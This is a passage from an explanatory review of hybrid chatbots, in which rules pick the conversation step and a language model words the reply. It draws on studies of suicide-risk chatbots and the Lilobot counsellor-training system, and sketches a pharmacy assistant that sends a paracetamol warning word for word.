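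The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 48% of the commercial chatbot apps in one study never directed suicidal users to emergency services. It concludes that safety depends mainly on whether the designers planned for clinical use, rather than on the type of AI. This is plausible because a fixed crisis message works the same way in scripted and generative systems. But the evidence comes from different products in different tests, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the technology.

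All of these studies concern health, where users often talk at length about their feelings. Customers with a quick question about opening hours may care much less about empathy. The Taobao experiment took place in customer service, but it compared an LLM with people, not a script.

### When rules choose the step and a model words it

The prompted chatbot in Sun and colleagues' first study was already a hybrid, because the script limited what could come next and the model wrote the sentence. Other designs divide the work differently. In *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026), a program asks students fixed questions in a set order. The LLM only judges whether each answer is relevant and writes a follow-up question if it isn't. *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (2024) gives the model more freedom. Experts write a script in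 ordinary language and divide it into sections, and the LLM receives the tasks for one section at a time.

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) measured what a hybrid adds to a rule-based system. Their chatbot, Lilobot, plays a bullied child so that new helpline counsellors can practise. Rules track what the child believes and wants, such as whether the child trusts the counsellor. The original version matched each message to one of a set of possible meanings (intents), updated the child's beliefs and picked one of four written replies.

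In the hybrid, an LLM does the matching and then writes a new reply in the style of those four. The rules still decide how the child's beliefs change. In a small test of 12 messages containing 14 intents, the LLM recognised all 14 and the original software recognised 12. Four people marked the same messages, and their median was 13.

Thirty-seven adults then played the counsellor with both versions, and 26 preferred the hybrid. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its behaviour as more human-like (0.79 against 0.35) and had a more favourable attitude towards it (0.86 against 0.13). The evidence that it was more engaging was weaker. Seven people complained of unnatural replies from the rule-based version, and four made the same complaint about the hybrid. The hybrid used a small model, Llama 3.2, and Al Owayyed and colleagues expect a larger one to do better.

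The hybrid gives the LLM the most freedom when a message matches none of the intents, because the LLM then writes a reply without any examples to imitate. This makes a practice conversation more natural, and an odd reply from an imaginary child does little damage. In a pharmacy, the assistant should have less freedom when it doesn't recognise a message. It should ask what the customer means or hand her over to a pharmacist.

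Strict rules can also make a system worse. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites Zhang and colleagues' finding about programs that make an agent follow a record of where it is in a task. The paper reports that these programs help when the agent often fails and the record contains enough information to decide the next step, but do harm when they enforce the wrong step. Tessa's crisis loop was a failure of this kind, since the rules kept the user in a conversation about suicide after she had said no.

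If the pharmacy follows PolicyGuard's example and lets a program decide when to give the paracetamol warning, the program can control the wording of the warning as well:

```
model:    list every product the customer is taking or asking about

program:  a product is missing from the table
              -> ask for the name on the packet
          only one product is listed
              -> ask what else the customer is taking
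          two products contain paracetamol
              -> send the pharmacist's warning, word for word
          anything else
              -> let the model answer, then check the reply
```

Sending the warning word for word matters because a paraphrase can weaken it. "Don't take both" might turn into "It's usually best to avoid taking both", which some customers would read as permission. The model could still write a friendly sentence before the warning, but the output check would then have to cover the whole message, in case that sentence contradicted the warning.

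The program can still enforce the wrong step. If a customer writes that she has stopped taking paracetamol and wants to switch to the powder, the model may list both products, and she will get a warning that doesn't apply. Mistaking her powder for one without paracetamol is worse, because the program then lets the model answer freely. But the pharmacy can measure these mistakes directly, because a pharmacist can mark a list of products as right or wrong in seconds. A few thousand real messages would give a much better estimate of the error rate than Lilobot's 12.
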